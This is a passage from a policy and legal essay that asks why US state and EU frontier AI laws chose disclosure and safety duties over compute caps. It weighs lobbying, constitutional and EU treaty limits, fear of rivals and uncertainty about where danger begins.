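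The reply is stronger for the later laws. By the time legislators drafted SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, they had seen the resistance to SB 1047, which allowed unlimited growth for developers who passed its tests. Anyone considering a cap could expect at least as much. The Assembly committee had already defended SB 1047 by noting that it had no ban above a compute threshold, which suggests that members thought such a ban would be a liability. They may have feared the companies' reaction, or thought that voters and colleagues would consider a cap unreasonable.

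Several kinds of evidence could show whether fear of the industry kept caps off the agenda. An early draft with a cap, and a staff memo explaining that it was removed because of expected opposition, would settle the question for one bill. Interviews would help, especially if drafters described the options they discarded before meeting any company. Researchers could also compare legislators who depend on the industry's money or jobs with those who do not. If fear of the industry kept caps off the agenda, legislators in safe seats far from any AI company should have proposed them earlier and more often than legislators who depend on the industry.

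Knowing what safety advocates requested would also help. If the groups behind SB 1047 asked Wiener for a cap and he refused, lobbying or the fear of it becomes a more likely explanation. If they never asked, the explanation must cover their choice as well as his, and campaign spending would be an odd reason for an advocacy group to hold back.

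## The case that the law left little room for a cap

Safety advocates and legislators may have avoided caps because they expected courts to strike them down. A state that capped training compute would be regulating an industry that sells worldwide, restricting a technology that produces text, and acting on a question of national security. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would sue at once. A legislator's lawyer could reasonably advise starting with a milder law.

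Some legal obstacles forbid a rule outright, while others only expose a government to years of litigation with an uncertain result, which a determined legislature can accept. Disclosure duties also carry legal risks, so this explanation holds only if a cap would have been clearly riskier than the laws that states passed.

### A state cap and interstate commerce

The U.S. Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer that states may not obstruct that commerce even when Congress has not acted, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts nearly always strike down a state law that favours local firms over outsiders. A law that treats both alike usually survives, but under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) a court can reject it if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

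The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let stand California's ban on selling pork from farms that keep breeding sows in cramped pens. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork and produce almost none of it, so the law mainly affects farms in other states. All nine justices rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. They disagreed about Pike balancing. Five voted to dismiss the producers' claim under that test, for differing reasons, but six wanted to keep the test for future cases.

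A ban on selling Californians access to models above a certain size would resemble the pork law. It would treat Texan and Californian developers alike, and both could still sell larger models in other states. But if a company can train and sell a dangerous model everywhere except California, the ban makes Californians only slightly safer, while they and the company lose a lot. A judge applying *Pike* might find that these losses outweigh the local benefit.

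A cap on training would do more to reduce the danger but cover less of the industry. California may regulate what happens in a data center in California, but a company could respond by training in Texas. If California then barred its own companies from training in Texas, it would be directly regulating conduct in another state, and *Ross* left room to challenge such laws. Only this ban on out-of-state training comes close to being forbidden. The other caps carry litigation risk, but so did the ban on dangerous releases in SB 1047, and California's legislature passed that bill.

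Disclosure duties face little risk under the Commerce Clause, because one published safety plan can serve every state and costs little to write. When business groups challenged two California climate disclosure laws, their Commerce Clause and federal supremacy claims failed early and only their free-speech claim went forward, according to Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Stays Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261*.

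### Whether training a model is speech

In the 1990s, the federal government required a licence to export encryption software, and two academics sued. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the First Amendment protected a mathematician's source code and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a rule requiring official permission before speaking. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it applied a less demanding test to government regulation of what code makes machines do.

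A compute cap would stop engineers from running training code on a very large scale, which is the code's function in *Junger*'s sense, but they could still write and publish the code.

Developers could reply that restricting the means of speech restricts speech. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that fell on a handful of large newspapers. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Because a language model produces text, a company might argue that it needs computing power as a newspaper needs ink. The state would answer that a cap applies regardless of what a model says and is meant to guard against weapons and cyberattacks. If the court agreed, it would probably ask whether the cap served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A state could meet that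 test, though it would have to explain why the cap also stopped large models that had passed every safety check.

Other limits on pace are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. A requirement to license each model would face the *Bernstein* panel's objection to prior restraints, which is strongest for developers who publish their weights. A ban on a class of capability may describe the outputs it forbids, and courts are suspicious of laws that single out speech by its content.

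Courts have begun to consider that question in a challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which add realistic intimate parts to pictures of people. The law took effect in August 2026 with penalties of $500,000 per violation. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI called the law a content-based restriction on speech and that the Justice Department supported the company. A judge refused to block the law in September, but mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The company has appealed. The ruling therefore offers little reassurance to a state that wants to ban a capability.

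### Compelled disclosure

A law that makes a company publish something raises a free-speech problem of its own. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts may apply:

- *Strict scrutiny* is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely can.
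- *Central Hudson* review applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review is the most lenient. It covers disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome.

The lenient test comes from a 1985 case about lawyers' advertisements. Ohio required lawyers who promised "no recovery, no fee" to add that a losing client might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court upheld the requirement. For years, courts applied the test to most factual disclosures by businesses.

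The test has since become less dependable. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made crisis pregnancy centers post notices about their services, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate hate speech, misinformation and other contested content. The same court blocked a law that made online services report the risks their products pose to children, because companies had to "opine on" those risks. Courts have been more willing to uphold requirements to disclose facts. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule that shops must warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets, although scientists disagreed about the danger, but later panels rejected cancer warnings over similar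 disagreements.

On 9 November 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on California's climate laws, drawing a distinction between facts and judgments that matters for AI. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) reports that the court allowed the state to require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court held that a second law, SB 261, was likely unconstitutional because it compelled "subjective, forward-looking judgments on a politically contested issue". It suggested that California could encourage voluntary reports instead. The ruling is preliminary, and the parties could seek a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court.

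California's SB 53 has duties on both sides of that line. A model's release date, languages and intended uses are facts about a product, but the summary of catastrophic risk assessments is a forecast about risks on which experts disagree. SB 261 required a similar disclosure about climate change from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold SB 53 uses. California could answer that SB 53 concerns dangers from the company's own product, that buyers use the summaries to compare models, and that a developer who thinks the risk is negligible may say so.

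The legal position of the safety framework is less clear. The *X Corp.* panel suggested that a state may make companies publish policies they already have, but SB 53 requires developers to write a framework on ten topics that the legislature chose. Incident reports are legally safer because they record events and go to officials.

A second California law, AB 2013, requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI has already challenged this disclosure duty in court. The company argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the lenient test and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility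 of prevailing" later, as Sokhansanj and Arnold report. The appeal is before the Ninth Circuit.

A cap is easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge than a requirement to publish risk reports, because a company can obey a cap without saying anything. To enforce the cap, a state would need to know how many operations each training run used, but that is a measurement of the company's own activity, like its emissions. A cap also doesn't require a company to reveal trade secrets.

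This doesn't make a cap legally safer overall, because no court has decided whether limiting training restricts the creation of speech, and a company has far more reason to fight a cap than a report it was already writing. But a drafter worried mainly about the First Amendment would not have chosen a law built on published risk assessments. The *X Corp.* decision came out in September 2024, a year before Newsom signed SB 53, so California's legislators had time to consider it. Under the doctrine, they had more reason to require safety testing and security, which are conduct, than to require publication.

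### The Senate vote and the executive order

Preempting state law requires a federal statute or a regulation that an agency issues under one. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a statute that displaced state rules for frontier models.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years, including caps and disclosure duties. The Senate rewrote the ban as a condition on federal funding, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Republican lawmakers and Trump officials tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*.

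On 11 December 2025, President Trump instead signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The order directed the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, solely to challenge state AI laws. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, and asked White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress.

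An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that state AI laws generally cannot be preempted without an act of Congress. Like any other plaintiff, the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal rule. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that treats laws like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The proposal isn't binding, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

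A state that defies the order can still lose money or spend years in court, but the order gives legislators little reason to prefer disclosure duties to a cap. It directs the Commerce Department to look for state laws that may unconstitutionally "compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information". It also tells the advisers drafting the national framework not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. A state that halted data center construction might therefore escape the proposed preemption, although that exemption probably does not cover a cap on training.

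The timing also fits poorly. Newsom signed SB 53 more than two months before the order. New York's March 2026 amendments came after it, but they removed a prohibition and kept the reporting duties, which are the most suspect under the order. Matching California did reduce the "patchwork" of state rules criticized in the order. Illinois then passed a law with audits while the task force was at work.

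### The Colorado litigation

The main test of the federal campaign so far involves Colorado's SB 24-205, a law enacted in 2024 that required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued the state's attorney general. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the company argued that the law would force it to alter its Grok model's output to suit Colorado's views, and that the law regulated conduct outside the state by covering any system that affected even one resident. After *Ross*, the argument about conduct outside the state looks weaker than the one about speech.

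The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued under the Equal Protection Clause that Colorado's effort to prevent discrimination was itself discriminatory, an argument that would not work against a compute cap.

Three days later, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request. The order, reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also bars the attorney general from investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has not yet filed that request. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

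Colorado replaced the law on 14 May. The new version, SB 26-189, drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs and the yearly impact assessments, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). From January 2027, companies must instead notify people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, explain unfavorable outcomes, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

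Colorado is the best example of a state that retreated from a duty of care to disclosure while facing a lawsuit. The suit may have hastened the change, but Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law As The FTC Signals A New* (2026) attributes the rewrite to concerns about compliance costs, and xAI had also attacked the old law's disclosure duties.

Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the case was still open in late November 2026, when Colorado adopted its final rules. xAI has 28 days from "final adoption" to ask for an injunction. It is unclear whether that period began in November or begins only when the rules take effect, which requires an opinion from the attorney general, publication and another 20 days. The deadline could fall in December or in the new year. If xAI files, the state cannot enforce the law until two weeks after the ruling.

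### What Congress could enact

Most of the obstacles a state faces would not stop Congress. The dormant Commerce Clause limits only states, and Congress's power over interstate commerce easily covers the training and sale of models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A state law also cannot preempt a federal one. Congress could set a compute cap, require a licence for each model, or halt large training runs until a set date. It already bars companies from operating a nuclear reactor without a licence or selling a new drug without approval.

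The First Amendment would still apply, but the Supreme Court has given Congress considerable room on national security. In January 2025, it unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok, an app used by about 170 million Americans, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law restricted speech and found it justified by the risk that China would collect users' data. A compute cap would affect speech less directly than that ban did. The cap's defenders would need evidence, which the companies would contest, that larger models pose dangers a narrower rule can't control.

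Congress could also authorize state rules that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, so it could let California cap models sold there. Or it could override state laws, as the FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill, would do for some new duties on developers. The lack of a federal cap therefore needs a political explanation. Congress has not enacted any frontier law, even a disclosure law, which would be much easier to defend.

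### Article 114 and two tobacco cases

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonize national laws so that its internal market works. The article contains no provision for limiting a technology because it is advancing too fast, so a cap would have to help trade between member states or remove distortions of competition.

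Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show how far this power extends. In the *Tobacco Advertising* case (2000), Germany challenged a directive that banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship by tobacco companies. The court annulled the directive, holding that the treaty gives the EU no general power to regulate the internal market. Differing national rules on advertising might hinder trade in magazines, but the directive also banned advertisements on posters, parasols and ashtrays, where a ban did not help trade.

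In *Swedish Match* (2004), by contrast, the court upheld an EU ban on selling snus, a tobacco that users place under the lip, everywhere except Sweden. Some member states had already banned snus, and the court accepted that the EU could respond to diverging national rules with a common ban. Protecting health could be a decisive reason for the measure, provided that the measure also dealt with a real obstacle to trade. Article 114 can therefore support a total sales ban.

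The EU could rely on *Swedish Match* to ban the sale of models above a certain size if member states had adopted different limits or seemed likely to. It may act to prevent future obstacles to trade, but only if they are likely. When the EU was negotiating the AI Act, no member state had capped training compute, and France and Germany were resisting even milder duties on the largest models. A cap on the training of models that nobody intends to sell in Europe would be closer to *Tobacco Advertising*, because its link to trade is weaker. The EU could still argue that differing national limits would distort competition between developers.

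Any measure must also be proportionate, meaning suitable for its purpose and no more restrictive than necessary. In *Swedish Match*, the court gave legislators wide discretion and asked only whether the ban was manifestly inappropriate. Opponents of a cap would argue that Article 55 of the AI Act is less restrictive because it deals with dangerous models without stopping safe ones. Defenders would reply that tests cannot reliably distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. A court might accept that reply, but legislators would not need it to defend disclosure duties.

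The AI Act shows that its drafters did not think Article 114 limited them to disclosure duties and safety minimums. It bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring, and Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) notes that further prohibitions take effect in December 2026.

The Commission's use of EU product-safety law as a template probably mattered more than the treaty. That law sets essential requirements for goods such as toys and machinery, lets manufacturers show that they meet them, and gives authorities the power to withdraw dangerous items. The Commission adapted this approach for AI in 2021, before ChatGPT, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later. Product-safety law allows any item that is safe enough to be sold, so a chainsaw manufacturer may double its saws' power every year if each new version meets the requirements. Drafters who start from this template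 will write safety minimums without having to reject a cap.

### The reasons that drafters gave

Legal advice to legislators and governors is usually confidential, so the lack of a public memo proves little. Still, the reasons officials gave at the time were mostly about policy. Newsom raised no constitutional objection in his veto message on SB 1047. The experts he then convened had law professors among their reviewers. The executive summary of their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommends transparency because the public and officials know too little about the industry. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment compared options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI systems, none of which limited how powerful a system could be.

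Legislators' votes are better evidence of what they thought the law allowed than their statements are. Lawmakers in California and New York voted for bans on releasing dangerous models, which raise much the same Commerce Clause questions as a ban on selling large ones. They evidently did not believe the Constitution restricted states to disclosure. Legal caution may have shaped details, such as SB 53's allowance for redacting trade secrets, which guards against a takings claim.

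The argument that states should leave the pace of AI to the federal government became prominent after the first laws passed. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, wrote the day after the order that Congress should have primary authority over the "direction, pace, and diffusion of AI innovation". He appealed to democratic consent, since a California law binds people who cannot vote in California. This is a serious argument against a state cap, but it also applies to SB 53, which Frazier criticized by name.

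## The case that fear of losing to rivals decided the outcome

A legislator confident that a cap would survive in court might still vote against it, because a cap binds only the developers a government can reach. Suppose California capped training runs at 10^26 operations. Its companies could train their next models in Nevada, or stay and lose customers to a rival in Texas or China that built something larger. Either way, someone would build the larger models, and California would lose jobs, tax revenue and the power to supervise any companies that left.

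Even people who fear AI can accept this argument, because a country that falls behind loses influence over how AI is developed. A government that hosts the leading developers can require them to test their models and report accidents. If the lead passes to a country with no such rules, developers there will build the same capabilities with weaker safeguards.

In a race, a cap also sets a company back far more than a safety duty does. Suppose rival developers triple the compute of their largest models every year. A test that delays each model by a month keeps a company permanently one month behind, with its rivals using about 10 percent more compute (3^(1/12) ≈ 1.10). If the company is instead capped at today's level, its rivals use 3 times as much compute after one year and 27 times as much after three. Fear of losing to rivals would therefore lead legislators to enact roughly what they did,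 safety duties that cause little delay, with no ceiling on growth.

The strength of this argument depends on where the companies are. Many leading developers are based in California, but they can train their models elsewhere. The EU has almost none, but it can set conditions for any company that sells there, so its rules also cover American companies. The US federal government has authority over most of the leading developers outside China, so the main worry about a federal cap is that Chinese developers would get ahead.

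### The fight over foundation models in Brussels

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their use and had no rules for *foundation models*, which the Act now calls general-purpose models. TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* reports that France proposed adding some in May 2022, while it was chairing the Council of member states. Eighteen months later, France led the opposition to such rules. Much had changed in between, including the release of ChatGPT, but France also now had an AI company it could lose. Three French researchers had founded Mistral AI in April 2023, and Cédric O, a former digital minister under President Emmanuel Macron, had become a part-owner and adviser.

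The European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the AI Act would have imposed duties on every foundation model. That month, O helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the draft would make Europe fall behind the United States. In October he said the Act could "kill" Mistral. Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German developer Aleph Alpha, said at an event the same month that regulators should deal with uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, was on the panel with him.

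By then, negotiators were moving towards a two-tier compromise. Spain, the Council's new chair, presented a text on 5 November. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it would have required every provider to document its model's performance and limits and show compliance with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in a public database, assess their systemic risks and meet auditing duties.

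Mistral and Aleph Alpha presumably hoped to build models in the upper tier themselves, which may explain why Europeans opposed it even though it would have applied mainly to American companies and given Mistral an advantage over OpenAI. Habeck had also warned that very large companies could cope with heavy rules while a company like Aleph Alpha might struggle.

At a meeting on 9 or 10 November (accounts differ), France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives ended the talks two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told IAPP that when he left the room, he would have put the proposal's chances at 10 percent or less.

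On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a *non-paper*, which is an unofficial document that sets out a negotiating position. They called for rules that would let European companies "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". They rejected the two tiers and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

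The mandatory part was a *model card*, a document in which each developer would describe its model's size, intended uses, limits and test results. A governance body could check the cards, but sanctions could follow only after an observation period, if developers had repeatedly broken the code without correcting the breaches, and after a further impact assessment. A Parliament official told Euractiv (2023) that the non-paper was "a declaration of war".

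On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept two tiers but subjected the most powerful models only to a non-binding code. Parliament insisted on stricter rules and largely got them in the final negotiations in December. Agence Europe wrote that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". The duties on models with systemic risk became binding and enforceable by fines.

Some details did change in the three governments' favour. The Act leaves much to a voluntary code, does not require outside audits of these models, and delayed the Commission's power to fine providers until a year after their duties began. Macron complained in Toulouse the following Monday that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. But when member states approved the deal unanimously, France's finance ministry said it now supported the text "because we have been heard", Agence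 Europe reported.

In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Jascha Bareis described fear of international competition as a story that technology companies tell to get weaker rules. He doubted that the EU should want to compete with a Chinese model built on surveillance. The ministers' arguments closely matched the companies', but the governments had their own reasons. Macron had announced €500 million to support AI "champions", Germany was nearly doubling its AI research funding to almost €1 billion, and Habeck said that Europe would not have won much with "the best regulation but no European companies". Mistral and Aleph Alpha were lobbying ministers who already wanted them to succeed, so it is hard to separate the influence of their lobbying from that of the fear of rivals.

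The three governments cited the race with America and China as a reason to oppose risk assessments and audits, but the core duties became law anyway. They did not cite it to oppose a cap.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

European concern about regulatory burdens soon led the EU to revise the Act. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

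Its largest change was to delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, lending and policing. Companies had expected to comply from 2 August 2026 but now have until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 if the AI is part of a product such as a medical device or a toy. Companies with generative systems already on the market also gained four months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output as AI-generated, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

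The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates, as National Law Review points out. The amendments even strengthened supervision of the companies that make those models. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for overseeing systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

If fear of losing the AI race had driven the Omnibus, lawmakers would probably have relaxed the rules on the most advanced models first. The law firm CMS attributes the delays to late standards and guidance and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The choice of which duties to delay also fits a narrower concern for European business. Banks, employers and manufacturers across Europe must follow the high-risk rules, while the heaviest duties on models fall mostly on American companies.

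### The governors and the White House

In his veto message on SB 1047, Governor Newsom noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned that the bill might curtail innovation. He did not predict that companies would leave, although OpenAI and Representative Lofgren had both warned of this. A year later, he signed SB 53, which applies to the same companies. Fear of rivals can explain both decisions if he thought a ban on dangerous releases would drive developers away and disclosure would not, but he did not make that comparison in the veto message.

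The evidence on Governor Hochul is less direct. Her redraft of the RAISE Act copied most of California's law, so a company would gain little by moving between the two states. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, praised her for trying to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. A patchwork raises compliance costs, but objecting to those costs is an argument about rivals only if someone also claims that they help China.

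The Trump administration has tied state regulation to the race more openly. Executive Order 14365 says American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". NPR reporter Huo Jingnan said in KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) that the White House sees AI as this generation's space race.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, questioned the administration's consistency. He told NPR that Sacks had also pushed hardest to loosen controls on exporting Nvidia's chips to China, which Toscano considered a far greater danger to national security than a state safety bill.

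### How Utah's disclosure bill died

Toscano was referring to Utah's HB 286, a state bill. Its sponsor, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, modelled it on SB 53, including the safety plans and the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The bill would also have required large developers to have a child protection plan for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia told a committee that the bill would not affect the development of models.

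The committee approved HB 286 on 27 January 2026 by eight votes to none. On 5 February the House "circled" the bill, postponing debate. A week later, the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo, called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda". It gave no reasons. On 3 March the House returned the bill to its rules committee, and it failed when the session ended that week. The Better Utah Institute's record shows that the bill never left the House, although Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the Senate.

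The House had set the bill aside before the memo arrived, so the memo alone cannot explain the bill's failure. But according to Model Republic, White House officials spoke to Fiefia several times in those weeks and urged him to drop the bill, so federal pressure may have begun before the postponement.

Utah's leaders gave some of the reasons that the memo left out. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, reports that Republican leaders opposed legislating on AI development because companies might leave the country to find laxer laws. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about states telling it what to do on national security. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security too, but he did not explain how a safety plan would endanger it.

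Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, was willing to make allowances for a company developing a model to compete with China, but not for one "selling sexualized chatbots to kids". The House acted on a similar distinction when it advanced a separate bill by Fiefia regulating how companion chatbots treat minors.

Some Republicans disagreed with the White House. On 3 March, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

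HB 286 required little more of companies than California law already did, and it would not have slowed any of them much. If an appeal to national security can stop a bill like that, it would presumably stop a cap on pace too, but such appeals cannot explain why three other states passed similar laws.

### Threats to leave

Companies that threatened to leave have so far stayed. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. OpenAI has since signed the EU's Code of Practice. So has Mistral, which O had said the Act could kill, though he was attacking a draft of the Act.

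Because SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI's prediction that engineers would leave California was never tested. SB 53 has applied there since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic went on to support a stricter law in Illinois. Companies that planned to leave because of such rules would be unlikely to support stricter ones.

This record is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a cap. They stayed under laws that required reports, tests and some staff time, whereas a cap could stop them from building their next model. Some losses are also hard to see, because a founder may choose another country, or a company may put its next data center across a border, without announcing why. Comparing where developers placed new training runs before and after each law would measure the effect better than counting the companies that moved out.

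### Countries with no leading developer to lose

If governments avoid caps because they fear losing leading developers, governments without any should be freer to adopt them. As a rough test, Schwab and colleagues' survey of twenty such jurisdictions found 127 prohibitions that apply to general-purpose AI. Of these, 90 ban a use, 13 ban a harmful outcome, and only 24 concern what a system can do. Just a fifth of those 24 are binding, and none of the 127 takes effect at a defined level of capability. The survey had no separate category for compute caps, but it coded bans, moratoriums and restrictions, so it should have included a cap written in any of those forms.

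This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but the test has a weakness. A cap on training in Switzerland or Kenya would achieve little, because nobody there trains frontier models. A ban on selling large models would cut residents off from products that people in neighbouring countries use. Governments may also hope to attract developers later. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues did not expect Canada to adopt economy-wide AI rules, because its government prioritises commercialising the technology. Fear of losing access or future investment could therefore discourage a cap even in countries with no leading company to drive away.

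South Korea is the most useful comparison because it has written its own binding rules. Its 2025 Framework Act and the 2026 implementing decree set a compute threshold and require AI companies to assess and manage risks. The survey's detailed findings count Article 30 of the act as a binding duty to evaluate models, although the survey's summary says only the EU imposes one. The act does not mention catastrophic dangers such as weapons or loss of control, and it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. A draft rule for companies above the threshold, open for consultation in mid-2026, may fill part of that gap.

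Korea's drafters could have added a ceiling on compute well above anything a Korean company had used. It would not have restricted those companies at first, so fear of losing a current leader cannot explain why the drafters left it out. They might instead have feared giving up the chance to catch up with rivals.

### An argument against every kind of rule

Politicians and companies warned of losing to rivals when they opposed audits in Brussels, a ban on dangerous releases in California and safety plans in Utah. Because they used this argument against all three, it cannot by itself explain which proposals passed.

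Differences in cost explain more. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI companies can comply with different rules in different markets cheaply, because they only have to change the documentation, not the model. A developer can write a detailed risk report for Europe and a short one for everyone else without giving a rival any advantage. The argument is weaker for safety measures that change the model itself, as many in the EU's Code of Practice do. It fails for a cap on training, since a company can't sell a model in any market if it isn't allowed to train it.

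Fear of rivals is therefore a better reason to reject a cap than to weaken a safety minimum. In nearly every documented case, though, opponents used it against safety minimums and disclosure duties, because those were the measures being proposed. It is harder to establish whether that fear also kept anyone from proposing a cap. A legislature that wanted a cap but was afraid to act alone could have written one that took effect only after named rivals adopted the same limit. None of the four enacted laws contains such a clause, which suggests that their drafters were not simply waiting for other governments to join them. However, a state senator in California or New York may have seen little point in writing a law that depended on the Chinese government's decisions.

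## The case that disclosure was the right first step

Even if legislators had not feared lobbyists, courts or foreign rivals, they would still have had to decide where to set a limit. In 2025 nobody could say with confidence which capability would be dangerous or how much compute would produce it. Defenders of the disclosure laws argue that it was therefore sensible to make companies publish their plans and report their accidents first, and to decide on stricter rules once legislators knew more.

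### Setting a limit without knowing where the danger begins

Suppose California had capped training runs at 10^26 operations in 2025. If better algorithms made a dangerous model possible at 3 × 10^25, the cap would not have prevented it. If the danger began only at 10^28, the cap would have blocked safe and useful models trained with up to 100 times the permitted compute.

A change in how companies improve models made it harder to choose a number for a cap on training compute. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that companies were increasingly using more compute when models answer questions, as well as in training. A cap on training compute would miss the gains from compute used to answer questions.

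Legislators often pick numbers without proof, as SB 53 does with 50 casualties, $1 billion and 10^26 operations, so uncertainty alone doesn't settle whether disclosure should come first. The decision also depends on the cost of a mistake in each direction. Suppose a one-year pause would cost $200 billion in delayed benefits and had a probability *p* of averting a $10 trillion catastrophe. The pause would be worthwhile if *p* were above 2 percent ($200 billion ÷ $10 trillion). Supporters of disclosure first say that nobody knows whether *p* is closer to 0.1 percent or 10 percent, and that a year of test results and incident reports might narrow the range. Those who would pause first reply that the catastrophe might happen during that year.

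John Bailey argues in an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, and that mandatory transparency at least holds developers to their safety commitments. If a statute named a particular hacking test, for instance, legislators would have to vote again whenever models outgrew it, whereas a company can update its own plan in a week. This is a good reason not to write detailed safety standards into law, but a weaker reason to reject a moratorium, which doesn't go out of date when the technology changes.

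### The California Report

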